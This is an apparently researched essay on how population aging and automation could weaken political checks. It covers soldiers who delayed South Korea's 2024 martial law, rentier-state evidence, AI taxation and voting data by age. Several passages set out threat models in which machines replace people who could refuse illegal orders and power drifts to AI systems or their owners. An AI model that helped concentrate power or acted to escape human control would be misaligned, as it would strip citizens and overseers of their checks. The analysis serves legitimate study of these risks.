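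The military sent about 1,500 troops, 12 helicopters and 107 vehicles, according to ministry data in Daum's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* reports that Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused the helicopters permission to cross Seoul's airspace three times because he got no clear answer about their purpose. The refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, and they reached the Assembly at about 11:40 p.m.

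Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Army Special Forces, had ordered troops to the Assembly. Three days later, when he had good reason to distance himself from the attempt, he said that he had defied an order to drag the lawmakers out because it was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Other troops went to the National Election Commission with orders to secure its servers. According to a lawmaker's account in The Korea Times (2024), they stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store.

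At about 1:02 a.m., all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that another helicopter carrying troops landed at the Assembly 12 minutes later but took off after about three minutes.

All eight justices of the Constitutional Court agreed to remove Yoon from office on April 4, 2025, and explained why in a 114-page decision, according to Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict, the court said that the Assembly had been able to vote quickly thanks to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, but that this did not make Yoon's violations any less serious.

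"Passive" is a fair word because many people at least partly obeyed. Soldiers broke windows to enter the Assembly. The court found that troops at the election commission restricted access, took employees' phones and filmed the computer systems. The court later also removed the national police chief because he had carried out orders he knew were unlawful, according to Newsday.

It can be hard to tell whether someone refused. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he was ordered to remove lawmakers, and that he told follow-up units to wait instead of crossing a bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. The defense ministry gave him a medal for refusing illegal orders, Herald Business reports. But in August 2026, special prosecutors indicted him for his part in sending troops to the Assembly and said his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders," according to The Asia Business Daily's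 *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

South Korea has since tried to strengthen these checks. Troops and police may no longer enter the Assembly's grounds without the speaker's consent, even under martial law (Michigan Public, 2025). *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the defense ministry is also considering rules that would let soldiers object to orders that may be illegal, and sometimes refuse them. Such rules would protect the public only when the orders go to people rather than machines.

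### What might change with fewer human soldiers

No government has attempted martial law with machines doing most of the soldiers' work, so any conclusion about it is an inference. Troop numbers alone probably matter little, and which jobs the machines do matters more. The 1,500 troops that Yoon's military sent were about 0.3% of the armed forces, and a force of 350,000 could easily supply as many.

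If software had controlled the helicopters' access to the airspace, it might have approved any flight with a valid military code within seconds. Its designers could instead have required a stated purpose, as Kim did, and fear for a career would not have weakened enforcement. But no one persuaded Kim to drop his requirement, while someone with authority over the software could have changed its rule that night.

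Machines could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation an illegal plan requires. Suppose that any one of them can stop the plan by refusing, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so, regardless of what the others do. The chance that someone stops it is

1 − 0.95^n

where n is the number of people. With 20 people the chance is 64%, but with three it is only 14%. Real soldiers influence one another, and a plan can survive some refusals, as the police blockade did. A leader who needs only three people can also choose the most loyal ones, which would make the chance lower still.

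Fewer participants would also mean fewer witnesses. The Constitutional Court heard 16, and Cho was one of several officers who described the orders they had received. Machines can keep more exact records than people, but those records help a court only if the people giving the orders can't delete them.

Replacing conscripts with career soldiers could also make troops more likely to obey orders against the public, because career soldiers depend on superiors for promotion, while conscripts soon return to civilian life. But the officers who delayed or defied orders in 2024 were career soldiers, so a professional army may protect the public as well as a conscript army does.

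Lee is worried about coups. At the August briefing where Ahn presented the troop plan, Lee pointed out that the army had been behind all the country's coups, and urged the ministry to merge the army, navy and air force academies so that army graduates would no longer dominate the top ranks. If the 2024 attempt had succeeded, he said, captains would have been watching community centers while sergeants crossed out newspaper copy and censored the internet. That form of martial law needs soldiers in every neighborhood and newsroom, but a small staff could do much of the censoring with a language model.

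### Reasons for doubt

Most of the systems in these plans are far from able to replace soldiers in a coup. Border cameras can't remove lawmakers from parliament, and neither could the vehicles in the October exercise, which scouted and cleared obstacles. GENAI is still a pilot that gives civil servants new tools. Unmanned weapons also need many people, any of whom could refuse to work. In a second article, Song (2026) points out that the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone, needs a pilot, a sensor operator and mechanics, and that more drones will require more specialists in communications and data.

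Governments also often require human judgment over the use of force. US policy, for example, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate" levels of judgment, but as Song notes, it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. An officer who approves a mission for 50 drones still provides a human check, but fewer people are involved than if each drone had its own pilot.

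Leaving posts empty also does political harm. In 2018 a Japanese government study group looked ahead to 2040, and The Japan Times (2018) concluded that depopulated rural municipalities with depleted finances would no longer be able to provide full services. An official's power to refuse illegal orders does little for a resident whose benefit claim waits for months because nobody is free to read it. AI that clears the backlog could give officials more time for difficult cases and appeals. It could also give a town a reason to cut those officials, just as the monitoring sensors gave Japanese care homes a reason to cut staff.

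Aging is also only one of several motives. Ahn cites the "demographic cliff," but The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) reports that he also pointed to changes in warfare, in which cheap drones can defeat expensive weapons. The United States is aging much more slowly than South Korea, yet its commanders there want similar systems. In Stars and Stripes, a US Air Force general gives military reasons, such as overwhelming enemy defenses and reducing the risk to pilots. South Korea would probably buy many of the same drones even if its birth rate were high, but it would have less reason to take 16,000 guards off the border.

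## Theories of why rulers depend on workers, and what aging changes

Hyundai's workers and South Korea's soldiers had influence because someone powerful depended on them. Several writers on AI apply this point to whole societies, arguing that governments serve citizens partly because they need citizens' labor, taxes and military service. If AI supplied all three, they argue, political checks would weaken even if no law changed. No country has reached that stage, so the evidence comes from history and from countries that depend on oil revenue, and applying it to aging requires a further inference.

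### Two versions of the leverage argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, through votes, boycotts and strikes. The other is institutions' need for people, which has this effect without anyone intending it. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and a state that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. The paper suggests that this second influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

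AI could reduce each kind of dependence. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI would gain less from educating its citizens. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders, and better surveillance could help a government stop protests before they began. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complex for most people to understand. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems for advice on legislation, and a government would lose less by taking away civil liberties.

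In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and large companies have two reasons to care about ordinary people. People earn them money through taxes or profits, and can affect whether they stay in power by voting or threatening revolt. AI that could do nearly all work would remove the first reason. In their example, parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has no economic reason to pay for the school.

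The two accounts differ most over who would end up with power. Drago and Laine expect people who control AI companies, land and energy to take most of the gains, at least for a while, which would be a case of concentrated AI control. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems, as competition pushes firms and states to hand decisions to them.

This affects the remedies. Drago and Laine want to spread control of AI widely, build systems that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions. Kulveit and his co-authors say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They doubt governments could reliably protect people's economic position, because companies that profit from replacing workers would use their profits to influence governments.

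The historical evidence for the leverage argument is mixed. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why elites extended the vote. European countries passed most universal suffrage laws around major wars, which fits the idea that rulers exchanged votes for military service. Employers' need for educated workers is a less convincing explanation, because schooling took decades to produce benefits, and these were spread so widely that a single factory owner had little reason to support it. Fear of an armed public is no more convincing, since countries with many guns are not noticeably more democratic. Von Knebel warns that modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases and that other causes are hard to rule out.

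### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state is a country whose government lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work. Drago and Laine expect AI to have an effect similar to oil's, which they call the "intelligence curse". In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that if rich countries' revenue came to look like that of the oil states, it would be a sign that the curse had taken hold.

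Oil revenue does not always lead rulers to neglect people's welfare. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each country's autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes such differences to the threat of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to build welfare states. Omanis got hospitals but not the power to remove the sultan, so good public services alone don't show that people still have leverage.

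Scholars disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. A meta-analysis of 29 studies reached a similar conclusion, and no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries confuse the effect of oil with other lasting differences between them. They followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarianism.

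Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments nationalizing their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

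If they are right, having a valuable resource matters less than whether the government gets the money. Most aging countries import their AI, so they are in the position of an oil producer before nationalization. Their governments could lose taxes on wages while the profits went to companies in the United States or China. That would make the governments poorer, but not independent of their citizens. The fiscal part of the intelligence curse is therefore a more immediate danger in the countries where the leading AI companies pay tax.

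The findings are also much weaker for countries that are already democratic. Some of the studies in Ross's review found that oil stabilized democracies, and others found no such effect. Swenson and Schmoll report in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge oil discovery has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, a fragile democracy. Before Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a capable civil service. It now has a national fund worth over $1.7 trillion. Drago and Laine warn that few countries can copy Norway, but Japan and Germany had well-established democratic institutions before AI arrived, as Norway did before oil. The finding about authoritarian governments is firmer, and it applies to China.

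*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* examines 36 countries whose oil production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after their peak, 33 had become more democratic, which fits the idea that rulers concede more when they need their people again. But as Drago and Laine point out, AI will not run out as oil does, so a country that came to depend on it could not expect the same shift toward democracy.

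### Fewer strikers, and retirees with less to lose

Neither version of the leverage argument focuses on aging, but aging could weaken political checks by leaving fewer people able to strike, giving more people an income that doesn't depend on wages, or making governments need AI revenue to pay pensions.

Aging probably has little effect on strikes if only the number of workers matters, because the OECD expects the share of people with a job to fall only slightly by 2060. The damage a strike does depends more on which work stops than on how many people strike, as the Hyundai dispute showed. Retirement weakens a union mainly when the employer uses machines to replace the workers who retire.

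Retirees' financial interests could matter more. Suppose AI cuts wages by 10% and raises company profits and dividends by 10%. A retiree whose $20,000 annual pension follows wages loses $2,000 a year. If her pension follows prices instead, she loses nothing, and if she was also receiving $5,000 a year in dividends, she gains $500. She then has little financial reason to join a campaign against replacing workers, and some reason to oppose a tax on AI companies.

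She may still care. Older Americans worry about AI even though most have no job to lose, and many retirees have children whose wages are at risk. Countries also differ in how they set pensions and how much retirees save, so a larger retired population could make some electorates more tolerant of falling wages and others less tolerant.

### Pensions paid from AI profits

The third possibility starts from how governments tax income. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculate that European Union countries tax labor income at 37.0% and capital income at 19.6% on average. So when automation shifts income from wages to profits, tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy.

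In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private industry and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education. The economy grows by 12%, but the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of national income if public services expand as people get richer. If governments hold services at their present level, the deficit falls by about 1.5%.

The model keeps workforce size fixed, so it leaves out aging. A hypothetical country can show what aging adds. It taxes wages at 37% and profits at 20%, close to the European averages, and has no other taxes. Over several decades, its total wages fall by a sixth, much of it because of retirements, so pay per worker need not fall. AI profits grow from nothing to $300 billion a year, and pension and care costs rise by half.

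| | Before | After, same tax rates | After, higher tax on AI profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| Other profits | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| AI profits | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Tax on wages | 222 | 185 | 185 |
| Tax on other profits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Tax on AI profits | 0 | 60 | 97 |
| **Total revenue** | **302** | **325** | **362** |
| Pensions and care | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| Other spending | 182 | 182 | 182 |
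| **Deficit** | **0** | **37** | **0** |
| AI companies' share of revenue | 0% | 18% | 27% |

The economy grows by 20% and the government collects more than before, but still falls 37 billion short. To close the gap, it raises the tax on AI profits to about 32%. AI companies then supply 27% of government revenue, close to oil's share in Norway.

Suppose a minister now proposes a safety rule that would reduce AI profits by a third. The government would lose about 32 billion in revenue, or 18% of what it spends on pensions and care. The minister might drop the rule even if most voters supported it. If pensions and care still cost 120 billion, the government could have kept the lower tax rate and run a surplus of 23 billion. The safety rule would then cost it 20 billion, leaving a surplus of about 3 billion.

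A government could escape some of this pressure by letting pensions grow more slowly than the economy. Bastani and colleagues find that if benefits only keep up with prices or wages, the savings more than cover the extra deficit in all their European Union scenarios. But those scenarios don't include a growing number of pensioners. The savings would also come from pensioners, whose share of the electorate is rising.

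The problem is harder for countries that import AI. Foreign owners of the capital don't pay the local consumption taxes that domestic owners would pay when spending their profits, and they may also avoid the local tax on capital. In the model, the deficit then rises even if public services stay the same. Such a government has less AI revenue to protect, but it also has less money for pensions, and it may offer foreign companies light regulation to attract investment.

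### Why aging might strengthen political checks

The same budget gives voters a reason to tax AI owners more heavily. If the invented country raised the missing 37 billion from wages instead, the wage tax would have to rise from 37% to more than 44%. Workers would resist that, and retirees would resist a cut in pensions, so the two groups could agree to tax AI companies.

Owners may answer that such a tax would drive AI abroad or destroy the profits it was meant to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests part of that claim in a model where companies supply less AI when the government taxes it. Output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. Revenue is 5% to 25% lower than if companies did not react, but it keeps rising with the tax rate throughout the range tested. The model limits how much damage the tax can do in each period, so a higher rate might still reduce revenue.

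Workers also gain leverage when they are scarce, at least until a machine becomes cheap enough to cap their pay. This can apply to the people who enforce a government's orders as well as to factory workers, as South Korea's plan to raise sergeants' pay shows.

Retired people have less leverage as workers but keep their votes, so the second of Drago and Laine's two reasons for powerful people to care about the public still holds. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article about the legal status of AI agents, uses the same point to answer the fear of disempowerment, arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Jackson and Woolley are less confident in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025). They say AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the "façade of democracy" remains.

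Heavy taxes on AI owners would not settle that disagreement. A government could take a large share of AI profits, spend it on pensions, and still let the companies run their systems as they liked, because each restriction would reduce the government's revenue. Retirees would get their money, as Omanis got their hospitals, but voters would have less control over AI. Aging increases the demand for taxing AI owners more than the demand for restraining them.

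### Labor scarcity after the Black Death

Labor scarcity has not always strengthened workers. The Black Death of 1346 to 1353 killed a large share of Europe's population. Afterward, serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's land, declined in western Europe but became harsher in eastern Europe. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity explained the eastern outcome, because landowners gain more by forcing people to work when free workers can demand high wages. Some historians used the same scarcity to explain why western peasants became freer. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner pointed out that a similar loss of people could not by itself explain opposite results.

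Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which both effects operate. A worker who refuses a landlord's terms gets

U − G

where U is what the worker could get elsewhere and G is the harm the landlord can inflict on anyone who refuses. If a peasant could earn 10 in a town but guards make leaving cost 4, the landlord has to offer only 6.

A plague has two opposing effects on what a landlord gains from force. With fewer people to grow grain, its price rises, so each peasant's work is worth more and force becomes more profitable. But towns also need workers and offer them more, which improves peasants' alternatives (U). The landlord then has to pay more to get hard work and settles for less of it, so he gains less from force. Coercion increases only if scarcity raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves their alternatives. Acemoglu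 and Wolitzky suggest that this happened in eastern Europe, where the fall in population probably raised grain prices more than it improved peasants' alternatives. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of plague and serfdom in the Baltics, also emphasizes the alternatives towns provided.

Institutions affect both sides of this balance. Force is easier to use when the law allows it, and a town is an alternative only if a peasant can get there and stay. The later cases fit the same pattern. Swedish workers gained influence when they could emigrate, while Mississippi landowners used guards to keep Black workers from leaving.

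Most workers in today's aging democracies can quit, so labor scarcity should usually help them. Migrants whose visas tie them to one employer are an exception. A government short of people could also lengthen military service or restrict hospital strikes. These measures would be far milder than serfdom, but like serfdom they would limit people's freedom to refuse work when labor is scarce.

Medieval landlords in both halves of Europe needed peasants and had to choose between paying them and forcing them to work. An employer with good enough AI needs to do neither. If other employers have the same AI, U also falls, because workers have fewer places to go. Forced labor then makes little sense, and people whose work nobody needs are in danger of being neglected.

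### Token taxes and other proposals

Some proposals are meant to replace the revenue that automation removes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research on a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. The tax would add a percentage to that charge, which the company would pay to the government.

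A robot tax is meant to bring the tax on automated work closer to the tax on human work, for instance by charging companies that lay people off when they automate. Irwin and colleagues consider token taxes, which are based on how many tokens an AI company sells, easier to enforce because the cloud companies that run the models could check the number sold. If a direct check failed, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on average use, and auditors would inspect the model only as a last resort. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, regardless of where the computers are. That would suit aging countries that import AI by giving them revenue from foreign companies.

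However, the proposed tax could miss much of the AI that displaces workers. Irwin and his co-authors would tax only final consumption and exempt services that one business sells to another, which avoids discouraging investment. A pensioner who pays for a chatbot would bear the tax, while an insurance company that replaces its clerks with an AI agent might not. Companies that run models on their own computers would also be hard to tax, because no sale takes place. The number of tokens in a sentence varies by language, so a uniform rate per token could tax speakers of some languages more than others, and they propose adjusting for this. They also acknowledge that the United States or China might block such taxes.

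A token tax might also increase the dependence it is supposed to counter. Irwin and his co-authors warn that governments dependent on AI revenue could lose interest in citizens' needs, and they want the tax in place before that happens. But a successful token tax would itself make governments depend on AI revenue. It would give a country that imports AI a stream of AI revenue, much as nationalization gave oil-producing states oil revenue in the 1970s. The money could pay for pensions, but it would not make anyone's work more necessary.

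Proposals to keep people necessary address their leverage more directly. Drago and Laine favor AI that helps people work better, and in the long run they want individuals to control their own AI systems. Aging makes AI that assists workers easier to justify, because a care home that can't recruit needs each nurse to do more. But competition pushes employers to replace nurses wherever a machine alone is cheaper than a nurse working with one.

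### Whether democracy rests on economic need

One objection to these theories is that people don't have rights only because someone needs their work. Governments in aging countries, for example, spend heavily on retirees, who no longer work and will never serve in the army. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives, but they expect the incentives to have more influence in the long run.

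The example of retirees is less decisive than it looks, because they may owe part of their security to other people's leverage. Today's workers expect to retire, and many have retired parents, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger the taxpayers and soldiers it still needs. Nobody can tell how much of pensioners' security depends on this leverage while most families still include someone who works.

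Norway is better evidence for the objection, because its democracy survived a huge oil income that did not come from its people's work. But about 70% of the state's revenue still comes from other sources, and oil never removed the government's need for Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

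## Political data on older electorates, protest and democracy

Retired people can't strike, but in most democracies they vote more reliably than the young. Their political influence, which political scientists call grey power, could help a society keep control over AI or make that control easier to lose, depending on what older voters ask of governments. Researchers have decades of data on elections, protests and the survival of democracies, but they gathered it to answer other questions, so any conclusions about AI have to be inferred.

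### The weight of older voters

According to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Transition Report 2025-26* (2025), the median adult in the average country is 42 and the median voter is almost 44. By 2050 the median voter should be 49. In Europe's advanced economies, the median voter is now 13 years from retirement and will be only 8 years from it in 2050.

Higher turnout among older people therefore adds about two years to the median voter's age, less than population aging will add by 2050. The worldwide figures are rough because the EBRD has turnout data by age only for countries in the European Social Survey and applies their average to the rest.

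Higher turnout among older people increases their share of the vote. For example, if 30% of adults are over 65, and 80% of them vote compared with 60% of everyone else, they cast 36% of the votes.

Older people also influence politics through campaign donations. The median donor in the United States is 66, and donors give more to candidates close to their own age. Many electoral systems also give aging rural districts more seats than their population justifies.

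### Whether older voters forgive a weak economy

In *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (2023), Vlandas argued that aging electorates let governments escape punishment for economic stagnation. Most retirees live on pensions and savings, so inflation hurts them more than unemployment does. Governments respond by protecting pensions and keeping inflation low, and they spend less on education and childcare, which would help the economy grow later. When growth is weak, retirees have little reason to vote the government out.

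The best evidence for the last step comes from a study by Vlandas and Abel Bojar of 65 elections in more than 25 countries. Pensioners were less likely to vote for the government when inflation was high, but they did not punish it for high unemployment. A weak stock market made no measurable difference to their votes.

If this finding extends to AI, retirees might not vote against a government that let AI put many people out of work, as long as prices stayed low and pensions arrived on time. Elections would then be a weaker check on how firms and ministries deploy AI, even with high turnout among older people. But retirees may react differently to job losses from AI than to those from a recession, since many already worry about the technology itself.

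The wider claim about stagnation has weaker support. Vlandas compares thirty countries since the 1960s and shows that those with more people over 65 have grown more slowly, but a shrinking share of workers would slow growth even if older people never voted. Older countries also spend more on pensions, but total spending rises automatically with the number of pensioners. Research that Vlandas cites found that individual pensioners do not necessarily get more, which suggests that tight budgets limit grey power.

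Britain is his main example. Its governments protected the state pension while growth was poor, and the Conservative Party stayed in office with the help of older voters. In 2019 it won 57% of voters in their sixties and nearly 70% of those over 70, while 56% of voters aged 18 to 24 chose Labour. Older voters' support did not keep the party in power indefinitely, and it lost office in 2024.

### What older people vote for

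The EBRD's analysis of votes partly tests this argument. It comb ​ined about 250,000 European Social Survey responses, in which people reported their last vote, with a database of party manifestos. The responses cover elections in 32 countries between 1999 and 2021. Coders for the database split each manifesto into short statements and assign each to a policy category, so researchers can measure how much a party emphasizes, for example, law and order.

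The table compares the parties that different people voted for. Positive numbers mean that a party puts more emphasis on the subject. The units are standard deviations, which measure how widely the parties people voted for differ. The EBRD estimated the effects of age and generation together, and controlled for education, sex, employment and differences between elections.

| Emphasis of the chosen party | Aged 65 and over, compared with 18–34 | Born in the 1990s or later, compared with before 1950 |
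|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | +0.15 | −0.11 |
| Right-wing positions overall | +0.12 | −0.11 |
| Law and order | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| The military | +0.11 | −0.17 |
| Opposition to environmental protection | +0.08 | −0.16 |
| Opposition to minorities | +0.07 | +0.06 (not significant) |

The first row is some evidence against Vlandas's argument, because older people chose parties that talked more about growth. It does not refute the argument, since a retiree can prefer a party that promises growth and then forgive it for failing to deliver. Elsewhere the EBRD describes older societies as less focused on growth, based mostly on surveys in which older people say they are less willing to take risks.

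Older voters' preference for law and order could affect how they respond to AI in policing and defense. Older people also have more confidence in the military, according to surveys the EBRD cites. Automating police or military work reduces the number of people who could refuse an illegal order, but voters who care most about security may mainly notice that the streets or the border seem safer.

These differences are small, and generational change counteracts most of them. People who turn 65 in 2050 will have grown up with different views from those who are 65 now. The EBRD found that average party positions, weighted by votes, hardly changed between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, although the spread of views grew. An older electorate in 2050 may therefore be no more supportive of law-and-order parties than today's.

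### Votes on AI by age

All of these elections took place before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how people of different ages would vote on AI regulation, a tax on automation or a candidate who campaigns on AI. The indirect evidence is mixed. Older Europeans are more likely than younger ones to believe that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, which might lead them to support regulation. But the EBRD also reports that older people tend to prefer taxes on labor to taxes on capital.

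That preference makes workers and retirees less likely to ally in support of taxing AI companies. If retirees dislike taxes on capital in general, perhaps because they own some, a party proposing to tax AI companies would first have to persuade them that these companies are different.

Aging would also shift most votes on AI only slightly. Suppose 60% of voters over 65 support a new AI safety law, compared with 50% of younger voters. If the older group grows from 25% to 35% of those voting, total support rises from 52.5% to 53.5%. One point can decide a close referendum, but a well-run campaign could easily have a larger effect. Voters' ages probably matter less than whether any party puts AI on the ballot, because few people act on their concern without being asked.

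### From closed borders to machines

Aging could have a larger effect on AI through migration policy. A government short of workers can encourage automation, or it can admit migrants, raise the retirement age or cut pensions, all of which voters dislike.

In surveys covering 35 countries, 71% of people wanted higher spending on pensions, compared with 43% for unemployment benefits. The gap was about as large among the young, so support for protecting pensions is not limited to older people. Later retirement is also hard to achieve. The EBRD cites IMF research showing that governments never implemented almost half of the policies they had adopted to encourage longer working lives.

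Migration on the scale needed to offset aging is even less popular. Many of the countries where the EBRD works would need net immigration of more than 1% of their population every year. In those that belong to the European Union, only 6.9% of people thought the government should admit many immigrants of a different race from the majority.

Whether aging will increase this opposition depends on the region. In the countries where the EBRD works, people become more opposed to immigration as they get older, and the youngest generations are more opposed than Generation X was at the same age. In the advanced economies of Western Europe, opposition does not clearly rise with age, and people have become less opposed over time. An aging electorate is therefore more likely to restrict immigration in Bulgaria than in Sweden.

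Automation may then be the easiest choice politically. A subsidy for care robots doesn't delay anyone's retirement or bring in foreign workers, whom a populist party could campaign against. The EBRD suggests that some societies may choose to rely more on technology, but doesn't test whether opposition to migration leads them to do so.

The natural experiments on German immigration and the Bracero program support one step in this argument, the link between fewer migrant workers and more automation. Neither shows that older voters caused the change in migration or that a government promoted machines in response. A more direct test could compare later automation in regions where an anti-immigration party narrowly won power with that in regions where it narrowly lost.

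Governments can also choose both, as Japan has. A country that prefers machines may still adopt them slowly. In a six-country survey, the EBRD found that early users of AI tended to be young firms with young managers, and an aging economy has fewer such firms.

*Demography and the Future of Democracy* (2020) argues that falling birth rates should help democracy spread, but that sudden waves of immigration from unfamiliar places have increased support for strongman rule. If that is right, an aging democracy that automated work instead of admitting more migrants might avoid some of this backlash, but it might also make its government less dependent on workers.

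### Rulers who grow old in office

Leaders are aging too. The average national leader is now about 60, or 19 years older than the median adult. The EBRD puts the 2023 gap at 26 years in autocracies, up from 19 in 1960, and at 12 years in democracies. It also says the gap in democracies has stayed between 15 and 20 years since 1960, which contradicts the figure of 12, but the gap in autocracies is larger either way.

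This gap is not mainly a sign of aging societies. Almost half of the world's autocracies are in Africa, where populations are young, so even a middle-aged president is much older than the median adult. But autocrats' average tenure has also risen, from about 4 years in the 1910s to more than 10 in the 2020s, partly because they live longer.

Longer lives therefore weaken the check that death places on dictators, which elections and courts can't replace. The EBRD cites a study of more than 400 dictators in 76 countries in which each additional year of a dictator's age reduced annual economic growth by 0.12 percentage points. The result held when the researchers looked only at leaders who died naturally or became terminally ill, so crises that bring new people to power don't fully explain it.

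### Quieter streets

Young people are the usual source of mass protest, and aging societies have fewer of them. *Youth Cohort Size, Structural Socioeconomic Conditions, and Youth Protest Behavior* (Nkansah, 2022) cites research finding that about a third of young people in the Arab world took part in the Arab Spring of 2011. In 2025 young people in Nepal brought down a prime minister and helped choose another within 48 hours, after the government banned 26 online platforms. Green European Journal (2026) reports that the protesters learned from movements elsewhere, but that TikTok complied with government censorship.

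Much of the research concerns violence. *Half a Chance*, by the demographer Richard Cincotta (2008), cites studies by Henrik Urdal and others that found a higher risk of political violence and civil strife in countries with many young adults. One explanation is that unemployed young men are easier to recruit. Cincotta argues that governments in such countries concentrate on limiting dissent, and that property owners accept fewer liberties in return for order.

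Cincotta (2023), in *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d'État*, compared successful coups with each country's median age between 1970 and 2019. Coups were also most likely in young countries, those with a median age below about 20. After the Cold War, they became much rarer in countries at every stage of aging, so international politics matters too.

Less unrest in older societies could mean that people there are more content, or that they are less able to challenge their rulers. The EBRD analyzed 2.5 million Gallup interviews in 168 countries and concluded that aging societies may be "more docile, but also sadder," which casts doubt on the first explanation. Younger people were more likely to have felt angry the day before, but older people reported more worry and sadness, and less enjoyment.

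There is also evidence that fewer young people means a weaker check. In *Demographic and Political Transitions*, Chaba, Dorsch and colleagues argue that a society's age structure affects how much people stand to gain from a movement for democracy. They find that a larger share of young people made a country more likely to democratize, especially during recessions. Riots and other limited conflict may be part of the reason.

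To separate cause from correlation, *Demographic and Political Transitions* (2024) predicts the share of young people from past birth rates in neighboring countries and, separately, from past climate. This rules out a country's own politics having determined its birth rate. The prediction from neighbors is less convincing if countries with similar birth rates also influence one another's politics, but the prediction from climate does not depend on neighbors' birth rates.

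Unemployment among educated young people may matter as much as their number. Nkansah describes research by Hannes Weber and others in which large youth cohorts lead to protests and riots when graduates have few job prospects. AI could give the smaller youth population of an older country the same grievance if firms stop hiring beginners, as some American employers seem to have done.

It is less clear that young people would protest in defense of democracy. *Anti-democratic youth?* (2023) analyzed 25,125 survey responses from young people in 39 democracies and found that they supported democracy more where their age group was larger. The Atlantic Council's *As democracies grow old, it becomes harder to adopt sound economic policies* reports that in South Korea, where that group is shrinking, some young voters have become disillusioned with democracy and more open to strongman leaders. One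 country can't confirm the survey result, but both sources suggest that a small younger generation may not make up for its size with a stronger commitment to democracy.

### Why older democracies have lasted

Democracies with older populations have a much better survival record than young ones. Cincotta's 2008 study measured the share of people aged 15 to 29 in the population aged 15 to 64. It counted a country as a liberal democracy if Freedom House, an organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed it as "Free." For five world regions, at five-year intervals from 1975 to 2005, the results roughly fit the line

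share of countries rated Free = 1.83 − 0.033 × Y

where Y is the average percentage of young adults. When Y is 40, the line predicts that 51% of countries will be Free. When Y is 30, it predicts 84%. Below about 25 it predicts more than 100%, so the formula can't describe very old countries. Each of the estimates behind it also rests on only five regions.

The ratings show this pattern even without the formula. FPRI's *Life Begins After 25* (2012) reports that since the early 1970s, Freedom House has rated about half of countries with a median age of 25 to 35 as Free, and about 90% of those with a median age of 35 to 45.

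In PRB's *Does a Young Age Structure Thwart Democratic Governments?*, Cincotta says that a young population makes it harder for a country to become a liberal democracy or remain one, with a stronger effect on remaining one. This partly conflicts with Chaba and colleagues' finding that young populations help countries become more democratic. The results can both be true if young protesters often win reforms that fall short of full democracy or don't last. Cincotta notes that youth-led movements sometimes force governments to reform.

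He also tested his theory with forecasts, which is rare in this field. In 2007 he and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council predicted how three groups of countries would change between 2010 and 2020. *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* (Cincotta 2021) compares the forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At least one of Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia would become Free | Tunisia did in 2014, but its president dismissed the government in 2021 |
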